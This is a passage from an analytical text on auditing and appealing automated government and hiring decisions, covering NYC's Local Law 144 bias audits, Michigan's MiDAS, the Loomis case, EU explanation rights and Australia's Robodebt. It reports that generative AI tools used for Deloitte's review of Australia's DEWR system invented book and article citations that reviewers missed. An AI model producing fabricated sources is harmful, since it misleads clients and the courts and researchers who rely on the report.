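Even a complete log is of little use until somebody compares it with a standard. An audit does this in six steps, and at each step it can miss a fault or fail to correct it. In the invented housing agency, the software matches payroll records to people by name and date of birth alone, and Ms Adler lost her allowance because of this fault.

| Step | What someone has to settle | How the agency's fault could survive |
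|---|---|---|
| Choice of system | Which software the audit covers | The agency submits the scoring model but not the payroll matching, which it regards as an ordinary database. |
| Standard | What counts as a fault | The auditor asks only whether the system treats men and women alike, and it mismatches both equally often. |
| Access | Which data, code and staff the auditor can see | The vendor hands over the scores but not the payroll records behind them. |
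| Test | How the auditor looks for faults | The auditor runs the system on made-up households, all with different names. |
| Report | What readers learn | The summary gives one overall error rate and omits that most errors affect people with common names. |
| Consequence | Who must act, and by when | The agency files the report and goes on suspending people. |

New York City's law on hiring software includes most of these steps. Researchers and state auditors have since checked how the law works, so it is unusually well documented.

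### Who has to audit under Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It forbids employers in the city to use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

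The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which tools the city's law covers. A computer must have at least partly determined the tool's inputs and their weights, so a tool that only follows rules written by people is not covered. The employer must also rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions.

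An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and experience 25% needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 35% and raises experience to 30%, the score no longer outweighs the interview and the employer no longer needs an audit, although most candidates would get the same result either way. The employer sets these weights and also judges for itself whether the law applies.

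*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers collected audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, and only 11 employers had published both.

An outsider can't tell how many of the 95% of employers without a report broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

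The 5% figure is also rough. The researchers drew the sample partly from employers they already knew had published audits, which would raise the percentage. They looked mostly at firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

New York City has a similar gap at the first step, because it relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. This may well be progress, but a longer list doesn't show how many tools are missing.

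### An impact ratio with 250 people missing

Local Law 144 measures bias with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

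In an invented example, a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. Applicants often leave questions about race and sex blank, and in this example 250 of the rejected applicants in the second group did so.

| | First group | Second group, everyone counted | Second group, as the auditor sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Selected | 300 | 200 | 200 |
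| Selection rate | 30% | 20% | 26.7% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The tool has treated everyone as before, but the ratio has risen from well below 0.8 to comfortably above it. The city's rule requires the auditor to leave the 250 out of the calculation and to publish how many there were. A careful reader therefore knows that 250 were left out, but not whether including them would raise or lower the ratio.

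Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how far applicants whose group is unknown could shift a ratio. They assume that all these applicants belong to the group in question, and that the tool selected either none or all of them. If the tool selected *s* of the group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Here the tool selected 200 of 750 known applicants, and 250 are unknown, so the rate lies between 20% and 45%. Divided by the first group's 30%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5.

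That range is too wide to be of much use, but the auditor could narrow it by also publishing how many of the 250 the tool rejected. If it rejected all of them, the ratio could not exceed 0.89 as long as the first group's rate stayed at 30%. The employer or vendor should already have this number, since it knows whom the tool rejected even when it doesn't know their race. The law does not require publishing results for applicants of unknown group, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend it.

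The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the department's worked examples, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.789, the only one in the example below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90, so there is a good statistical reason to leave such groups out. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, and a reader can work out the ratio from the published rates. However, if auditors only look at one year's data at a time, they may never have enough evidence about the smallest groups.

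For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, but few employers advance half the people who apply. If 500 of 1,000 people in each of two groups score above the median, the ratio between the groups' shares is 1.00. An employer that interviews only the top 200 might still find 140 from one group and 60 from the other, a ratio of 0.43.

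### What the auditors published

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate limits, 70% of the impact ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

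At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits, whereas Wright and colleagues found only nine low ratios among 386 (2.3%). Much of the difference could come from counting audits in one study and ratios in the other, because one audit contains many ratios. The department's example has 23. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, an audit of that size would have a 42% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

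Some audits hardly tested the tool. When an employer has too little real data, the rule allows "test data", which the auditor must explain but doesn't have to make realistic. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit couldn't show how the tool treats anyone.

Real data can also mislead, because the rule lets employers that use the same tool pool their records. An employer that contributed very little data may rely on the pooled audit, even if it sets a much stricter cut-off than the others. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably contained results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling gives small employers enough data for a meaningful calculation, but a candidate who reads a pooled report can't tell what results the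 tool produced for that employer.

A simpler error was that 54% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio above 1. This is impossible by definition, because the ratio compares each group with the most selected group. The error generally arose because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

### Auditors' access and independence

Most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor. The law binds the employer, but the vendor holds the model and the training data, which neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law gives the auditor no basis for demanding more than the vendor is willing to provide.

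An auditor needs only a table of applicants and outcomes to calculate the impact ratio. To find out why a ratio is low, the auditor has to change an application and see how the score changes, which requires at least being able to run the tool. Gerchick and colleagues favour letting the auditor run any test through a remote connection without seeing the vendor's code or model weights. This would address most concerns about trade secrets.

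The rule is fairly strict about an auditor's ties to the tool. To count as independent, an auditor may not have helped to build, sell or use it, and during the audit may not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, because the employer has to pay an auditor. An employer can still choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient.

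Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, including tools for which most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, or clients whose tools fail may not publish. The second explanation has some support, since Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. They also know of an employer that took down a report with low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool.

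### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Candidates also cannot complain about a tool they don't know about, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to have notified them.

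The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. One company may account for several of these, and nobody has yet established that each was a violation. The gap still suggests that the department's review was not thorough. The Comptroller noted that the department's reviewers had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

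Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. Both reviews therefore examined employers that had at least tried to comply, and however thorough they were, they could not have found an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations beyond complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a department that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence even if many employers broke the law.

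Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller's staff, by Timko and Schmidt's account, think that it may. Either way, nobody needs special powers to read a company's website. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

The department has since changed direction. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff and whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. To reach employers that have published nothing, he will have to ask them how they weigh their tools' scores, since their websites won't show it.

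### Findings that nobody has to act on

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 even if its published audit shows a large disparity. In the department's second worked example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The rule presents this as a properly conducted audit and requires nothing further of the employer. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* confirms that, under the department's guidance, employers need not act on the results.

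There is a case for this design because the four-fifths rule is crude, a low ratio in a small group can be due to chance, and a hard minimum would encourage employers to adjust their data until they passed. Publication is supposed to let job seekers avoid employers with bad results instead. But the students in Wright and colleagues' study clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing, and the researchers judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide a candidate's choice.

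Other laws may supply the missing consequence for a bad audit result. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its Human Rights Law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever the employer intended. A rejected candidate could use a published ratio of 0.33 as evidence under that law. This makes a bad result more expensive for an employer, but also gives the employer a stronger reason to hide it. Fines under Local Law 144 for one continuing violation can reach at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. A legislature could reduce this conflict by requiring employers to file every audit with the regulator, including those with bad results.

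An operator can also leave a fault uncorrected for years after its own staff find it. Australia's employment department, DEWR, took more than three years to release a fix for a coding error that its IT staff had found in the Targeted Compliance Framework. The staff had the access and skill that New York's auditors often lack, and they had already found the fault, so a better test would not have helped. A rule that halts the affected penalties until the code is repaired would have given the department a reason to fix it sooner.

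### Deloitte's review and its invented sources

In December 2024 DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to check the same system's code against legislation and policy. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. DEWR has accepted the report's central criticism, that the software did not properly implement the law.

On 22 August a journalist told DEWR that a welfare academic had found sources in the report that did not exist. They are listed in correspondence later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had never written them, and another was a journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams. Deloitte had cited one of the books on five pages. It had also given the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and cited it for a point about software design, although according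 to the complaint the article is an argument about excessive conditions on welfare.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance (2025). Just before issuing the report, its team had used two generative AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff had reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. Deloitte also wrote that it had told DEWR the cause. DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied that Deloitte had at no point told the department that AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of the fee, $97,587.11.

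Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September, with new references and a new case summary. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Rishniw wrote that the report's errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". Deloitte answered that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations, and that it stood by them.

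Each is partly right, because the findings rest on different kinds of support. Anyone with the statute and the system's rules can check whether the software cancelled payments without the discretion that the law required. The Ombudsman investigated that question himself and found the cancellations unlawful, so a court or researcher can safely rely on that conclusion, preferably by citing the Ombudsman. A recommendation that rested on a non-existent book has lost its support, even if it is sensible. If Deloitte could replace the book without changing a word of the recommendation, the recommendation probably never depended much on the book.

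Findings that rest only on Deloitte's reading of the code are the hardest to judge. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to help with that reading, but the report's methodology did not mention the tool until Deloitte corrected it in September. Deloitte has admitted errors only in the citations and the case summary, so there is no evidence that its analysis of the code was wrong. But its staff had reviewed the citations too, and the errors remained. Before relying on such a finding, an investigator should ask which lines of code it concerns and have someone else read them. She should also note which version of the report she is citing, since the July and September texts differ.

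### Auditing totals and auditing single decisions

Deloitte examined a system's rules, and New York's auditors count results, but neither method would show a rejected applicant whether the tool had treated her properly. An impact ratio can also stay the same while a tool makes serious mistakes. For example, a fault that deletes the work history of 50 good candidates in each of two equal groups denies 100 people a fair chance, but it lowers both selection rates together and barely changes the ratio.

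Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes to audit each decision separately. The auditor changes every item in a candidate's file that reveals or stands in for a protected characteristic, such as sex or age, to the value typical of the favoured group. She leaves skills and experience unchanged and runs the tool again. The difference between the two scores, in points, is the bias in that decision.

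Suppose the tool advances anyone who scores 70 or more. One candidate scores 66, but 73 after the change, so a bias of −7 points kept her from getting an interview. Another candidate's score rises from 40 to 47. The bias is the same size, but she would have been rejected either way. The method flags only the first candidate, so a human reviewer can start with her.

In a test on American census data, with high income standing in for being hired, a reviewer who read the method's top-ranked 5% of decisions would have found 55% of the people harmed by their protected characteristics, compared with 6% if she had chosen cases by group membership. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Barach, who works independently, counts people as harmed when the change reverses their result, and ranks cases by how far the same change moves their score. The test shows that the ranking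 is efficient, but not that it finds discrimination as a court or an experienced recruiter would define it.

The method also detects only the influences the auditor chooses to test. If a tool marks people down for their postcode and the auditor regards postcode as harmless, the postcode stays in both runs and the result doesn't show the bias. Barach reports that correcting the flagged decisions did not bring the groups up to the four-fifths level, because even qualifications partly reflect group membership. The auditor must also be able to run the tool twice for every candidate, and many of New York's auditors can't run it at all.

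Auditing individual decisions is not necessarily more thorough either. DEWR routinely reviewed individual decisions and still missed a fault that every cancellation shared.

Most of these audits would have missed the mistake in Ms Adler's case. The agency's suspensions might have a flawless impact ratio, and changing her sex or age group in Barach's test would leave the other woman's job in her file. To find that mistake, someone has to check a random sample of suspensions against an independent source. If 5% of the month's 600 suspensions rest on mismatched records, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. If hers is the only one, the sample has a one in six chance of including it, and the agency will probably learn of its mistake only if she appeals.

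## Notices and reasons too thin to appeal from

Ms Adler can appeal only if she knows that the agency has made a decision about her and knows the deadline for objecting. To have much chance of winning, she also needs to know which facts the agency relied on and which rule it applied. She could then say that the full-time job belongs to another woman, and she would know that the rule required the agency to give her fourteen days to answer.

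It also helps her to know that software made the decision. She will probably argue with an officer's judgement if she believes one studied her file, but will ask to see the lists if she knows that a program matched them. The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms in the EU to disclose this when they remove a user's post, but many other operators don't have to.

### Fraud findings by questionnaire in Michigan

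From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) used logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions that lead to a result, and did not learn from data. The case is still relevant to machine-learning systems because much of the problem was what the agency told people, and such a system could have sent the same letters.

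MiDAS searched a claimant's records for discrepancies, flagged the claim, sent a questionnaire, decided whether she had committed fraud, and collected the money from her tax refund or wages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). If she did not return the questionnaire, the software found fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, according to a federal appeals court's 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw).

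In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had ruled earlier that the forms were "insufficient to inform them of fraud accusations". The software could therefore find someone guilty of fraud for ignoring a letter that did not make clear what the agency suspected. The four people still suing by 2023 had also stopped receiving benefits before the agency flagged them, so they had little reason to watch for its letters.

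| What a person needs to know | What the Michigan agency told people |
|---|---|
| That there is a decision | It sent notices, but one claimant, Teddy Broe, said its earlier messages had not reached him. |
| That software made it | The forms carried the agency director's name under "authorized by". |
| The facts | The questionnaire did not describe the suspected wrongdoing specifically. The later notice named the employer and the period. |
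| The rule | The later notice cited the statute. |
| The deadline | The later notice gave 30 days. |

The two federal courts disagreed about the later notice. The trial judge thought it described the accusation adequately but came too late, because the agency had already ended the person's right to benefits and demanded repayment. The appeals court replied that the agency took no money from these four people until months or years afterwards, and that Michigan law offered several levels of appeal in the meantime. The appeals court granted two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly condemned such a procedure. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, so an operator can't cite the ruling as approval of them.

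The appeals court was right about when the money moved, but if a person did not object within 30 days, the fraud finding against her became final and the later levels of appeal were of little use. When people called the collections unit to ask about an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow them to transfer the call.

Answering the questionnaire did not always help either. In October 2014 the agency asked Grant Bauserman and his former employer about suspected unreported earnings. Both replied that he had not worked there at the time, according to an earlier opinion in his case, available on FindLaw. In December the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It declared its findings "null and void" in September 2015 and returned the money,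 as the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) records.

By then the agency's director had switched off automatic fraud findings, after staff told her the system found fraud too often. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor warned her that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". She answered that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. A state audit the next spring concluded that the agency needed to better explain why it accused people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

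The plaintiffs in the federal case alleged that over 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The agency's own review, completed in 2017, reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Some of the people whose findings were reversed may still have been overpaid, since an overpayment can be an honest mistake. Human involvement seems to have helped, but wrongly accusing people of fraud 44% of the time is still very bad.

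In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Bauserman and others could seek damages from the state, because ordinary benefit appeals offered no adequate remedy for what they alleged. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim, and the third would have refused damages in this case under an older test. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a survey of legal cases, records a $20 million settlement.

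### Houston's teachers and Eric Loomis

A Michigan claimant who read the later notice could at least dispute the employer and period it named. A score is harder to dispute when its formula is secret, and two American courts reached different results on this issue within a year of each other.

Houston's school district used a statistical model from the software company SAS to rate teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved, and relied on low scores to dismiss some of them. SAS kept the formula secret. When teachers sued, their expert got limited access but still could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores, and correcting one teacher's score could change those of others. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their due-process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He reasoned that if the secrecy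 was incompatible with due process, the district should stop using the scores for such decisions; he did not want to force SAS to publish its formula. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The report rated Loomis high risk, but the company would not reveal how the tool weighed the factors in its scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check his own answers and criminal record and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court ruled that a COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how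 long, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but considered the court's poor understanding of COMPAS a significant problem.

The cases differ mainly in how much depended on the score. A Houston teacher could lose her job largely because of her score, while the Wisconsin court treated the defendant's score as one consideration among several. That distinction is sound only if the judge would have passed the same sentence without the score, which is hard for a defendant to disprove. Houston is also the weaker precedent, because the case settled before trial.

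The Wisconsin court's other reason was that Loomis could check the inputs, but doing so would reveal only some errors. If a programmer types 30 instead of 3 for the points added for a previous arrest, the defendant can confirm that his record correctly lists one arrest but cannot see that his score is 27 points too high.

### What an operator must explain in Europe

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a secret credit score in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, but the customer had not received enough to understand this one.

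The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. A general description of how credit scoring works is therefore not enough, and neither is a complex formula, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

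If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. This is better than what Loomis had, because someone other than the vendor at least examines the secrecy claim. But the review takes time, and a person with a month to appeal could miss the deadline while waiting for the decision.

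The right in C-203/22 concerns decisions that software makes alone. Article 86 of the EU AI Act will cover more cases, because it applies when an operator takes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if an officer signs it. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, provided the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it probably won't apply to anyone before December 2027.

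Ms Adler's agency would have to tell her that a model scored her and that the score led to the suspension. Article 86 does not expressly entitle her to the payroll record, although she can request her personal data under the GDPR. She also has to know that a system was involved before she can ask about it. Article 26 will require operators to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but that duty doesn't begin until December 2027 either.

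### Evidence and success in 168 cases

Stewart, an independent researcher, argues that an explanation is of little use to a person who can't check it. He divides failed challenges into five types, which Ms Adler's case can illustrate.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The letter mentions only "a change in your circumstances". |
| Explanation without evidence | The letter mentions an undeclared job, but the agency will not show her the payroll record. |
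| Evidence without a forum | She has the record, but nobody accepts appeals. |
| Forum without standards | A panel hears her, but no rule says what she must prove. |
| Standards without remedies | The panel agrees with her, and the agency does not resume payment. |

He then collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. In those 120, people succeeded in 1 of the 11 cases where they had no access to evidence and in 101 of the 109 where they had full or partial access. Good explanations made no visible difference, since the person failed in all four cases where they had received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

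The gap is very large, but much of it may come from which cases Stewart could find. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and operators who must hand over damaging documents often settle. A strong case may also persuade a judge to order disclosure in the first place. Stewart acknowledges all this and does not claim that access causes success.

Stewart's coding adds to the problem. When it was unclear whether plaintiffs had partial access or none, he chose "partial" if they could state a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50. A plaintiff with good facts can often state such a claim without having obtained any evidence from the operator. The rule therefore puts strong cases in the group with access and leaves weak ones in the group without it, which creates some of the difference between the groups. It does not explain the whole difference, because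 people with full access still won 45 of 51 cases.

Stewart also did all the coding himself. He recoded 50 cases two weeks later and agreed with his earlier judgement on access in 47. That is good consistency, but a second person might have read the cases differently. For example, Stewart puts Loomis in the group without access, although Loomis had his individual risk scores, which Stewart's own definition counts as partial access.

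The case list in the study's appendix does not match the headline figures. Counting its entries gives 1 success in 14 without access and 94 in 101 with it. Three of the failures without access (against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn) appear in the main text as failures with access. Counting them that way gives 1 in 11 without access and 94 in 104 with it. The rates hardly change, but a court or regulator should check the underlying data before quoting the exact numbers.

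Some entries also fit the argument poorly. Three of the failures without access were drivers' cases against Uber or Lyft that ended because of arbitration clauses, and evidence might not have changed the outcome. The New York Comptroller's audit of hiring-tool enforcement is counted as a success, apparently twice, although no applicant won anything from it.

The study is still useful for showing the different ways plaintiffs lose. It also contains six cases against online platforms in which, by Stewart's account, the plaintiffs had full access but lost because American law shields platforms from liability. To succeed, a person needs both the evidence and a law under which it can support a claim.

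### "You would have passed if ..."

Many researchers favour counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have produced a different result. For example, a bank might write, "We would have approved your loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." Software can generate these easily without revealing the model, and nearly everyone understands them. The EU's Court of Justice seems to have had something similar in mind in C-203/22.

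Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether a counterfactual explanation helps someone challenge a decision. They distinguish recourse, which is learning how to get a better result next time, from contestability, which is having information to support a demand that a past decision be revoked. For contestability, the information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review.

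Advising an applicant and giving them grounds for a complaint usually require different explanations. "You would have got an interview with one more internship" is good advice, but it implies that the employer was right to reject the applicant. "You would have got an interview if you were white" is very strong grounds for a complaint, though useless as advice. Both can be true of the same rejection. An employer that may choose which one to send will prefer the internship explanation, and standard methods may select it anyway because they look for the smallest change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

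A counterfactual about a legitimate factor can occasionally support a challenge too. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron. That pattern doesn't fit this man because he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, but he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to notice the error.

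Huang and Grote therefore propose that the affected person choose a limited number of altered applications to run through the model, with help from a case worker who understands both the law and the software. Stewart proposes a similar right, with 50 queries per decision. In his example, a 58-year-old applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

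Fifty queries may not be enough, because a model can treat a combination of characteristics differently from each one alone. A black woman might still be rejected if she changed only her race to white or only her sex to male, but be accepted if she changed both. If race, sex, age and disability each had one alternative value, she would need 2⁴ − 1 = 15 queries to test every combination. With two alternatives each, she would need 3⁴ − 1 = 80. A higher limit would make it easier for someone to copy the model or extract private information from it. The operator could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

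Queries are a poor way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. A counterfactual reveals the mistake only if it mentions her debt-to-income ratio, and she may receive one about her savings. They recommend that the bank show her the figures it holds and ask whether they are right. The housing agency could do the same for Ms Adler in its first letter, so that she could see the job was not hers without using queries or a case worker.

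## Appeals that are unused or change nothing

Suppose the housing agency does send Ms Adler the payroll record, and she replies that the job belongs to another woman. Most people in her position never get this far, and her appeal can still fail in several ways.

The agency may reject her letter as late, even if she spent most of the time limit waiting for the record. If the letter is in time, somebody has to decide whether she receives the allowance during the appeal. Without it, she may lose her flat after two months, before winning the appeal after four. The officer who reviews her file may be the one who chose the threshold, or may have authority only to confirm that her score was above 80. The officer may also ask her to prove that she never worked for the employer, which is difficult because companies don't issue certificates to people they have never employed.

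Even if he believes her, the remedy may not last. The agency pays the missing rent, nobody corrects the payroll record, and the software suspends her again the following month. The other households the software matched to strangers' jobs stay suspended too.

### Robodebt and the $1,000 fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at several of these stages. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) used it to reclaim benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The scheme was simple automation, not AI, but it is relevant here because people won appeals for more than two years while the department kept making the same mistake. Those appeals would have been no more effective if the scheme had used machine learning.

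Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The department had annual earnings from the tax office, so its software spread them evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

If a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13, her annual earnings are $26,000. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, an amount she did not earn in any of them.

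Suppose she claims a benefit only while she is out of work. The benefit, invented here to keep the numbers simple, pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

| | Her real earnings | The average |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × $800 = $200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,600 |

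She reported her earnings truthfully and received the right amount, $7,800. The department now demands $5,200 back.

Averaging works for somebody who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so. Students are especially unlikely to, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

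The law required the department to establish that a person owed money. In practice, the department sent people letters asking for their fortnightly earnings, sometimes from years earlier, and used average earnings if they did not supply them. Someone who had thrown away their payslips could therefore face a debt of thousands of dollars. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some people could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department's markers for vulnerable people, which should have kept some of them out of the scheme, often lapsed. The department also passed some debts to private collection agencies, which had an incentive to mention the enforcement powers available if people did not pay.

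### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

In early 2015, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, repeatedly told Human Services that the scheme would need new legislation, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. The proposal that reached Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and the royal commission found the proposal misleading.

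People who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT). Bill Shorten, the minister who later dealt with the scheme's aftermath, said in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the first rulings against averaging came in 2016. He was attacking his political opponents, but the rulings are not in dispute. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member and welfare-law scholar, decided several cases against the department.

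The department did not appeal the tribunal's rulings or change the scheme. The royal commission said, as reported by The Canberra Times, that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The tribunal did not publish rulings at this first level. An appeal to its second level would have made them public, so by not appealing, the department also kept them out of the news. People who won could escape their own debts, but the next person to receive a letter had no way of knowing that the tribunal had already rejected the method behind it.

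The royal commission asked the manager of the department's appeals branch why she had not read a key ruling. According to The New Daily (2023), she replied that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Her staff no doubt had other work, but instead of reading every decision, somebody only had to record why the department lost each case and notice when the same reason kept coming up.

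In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish her debt. That month it announced it would stop raising debts on averages alone. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. By then the department had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The New Daily put the settlement at $1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with $112 million in compensation.

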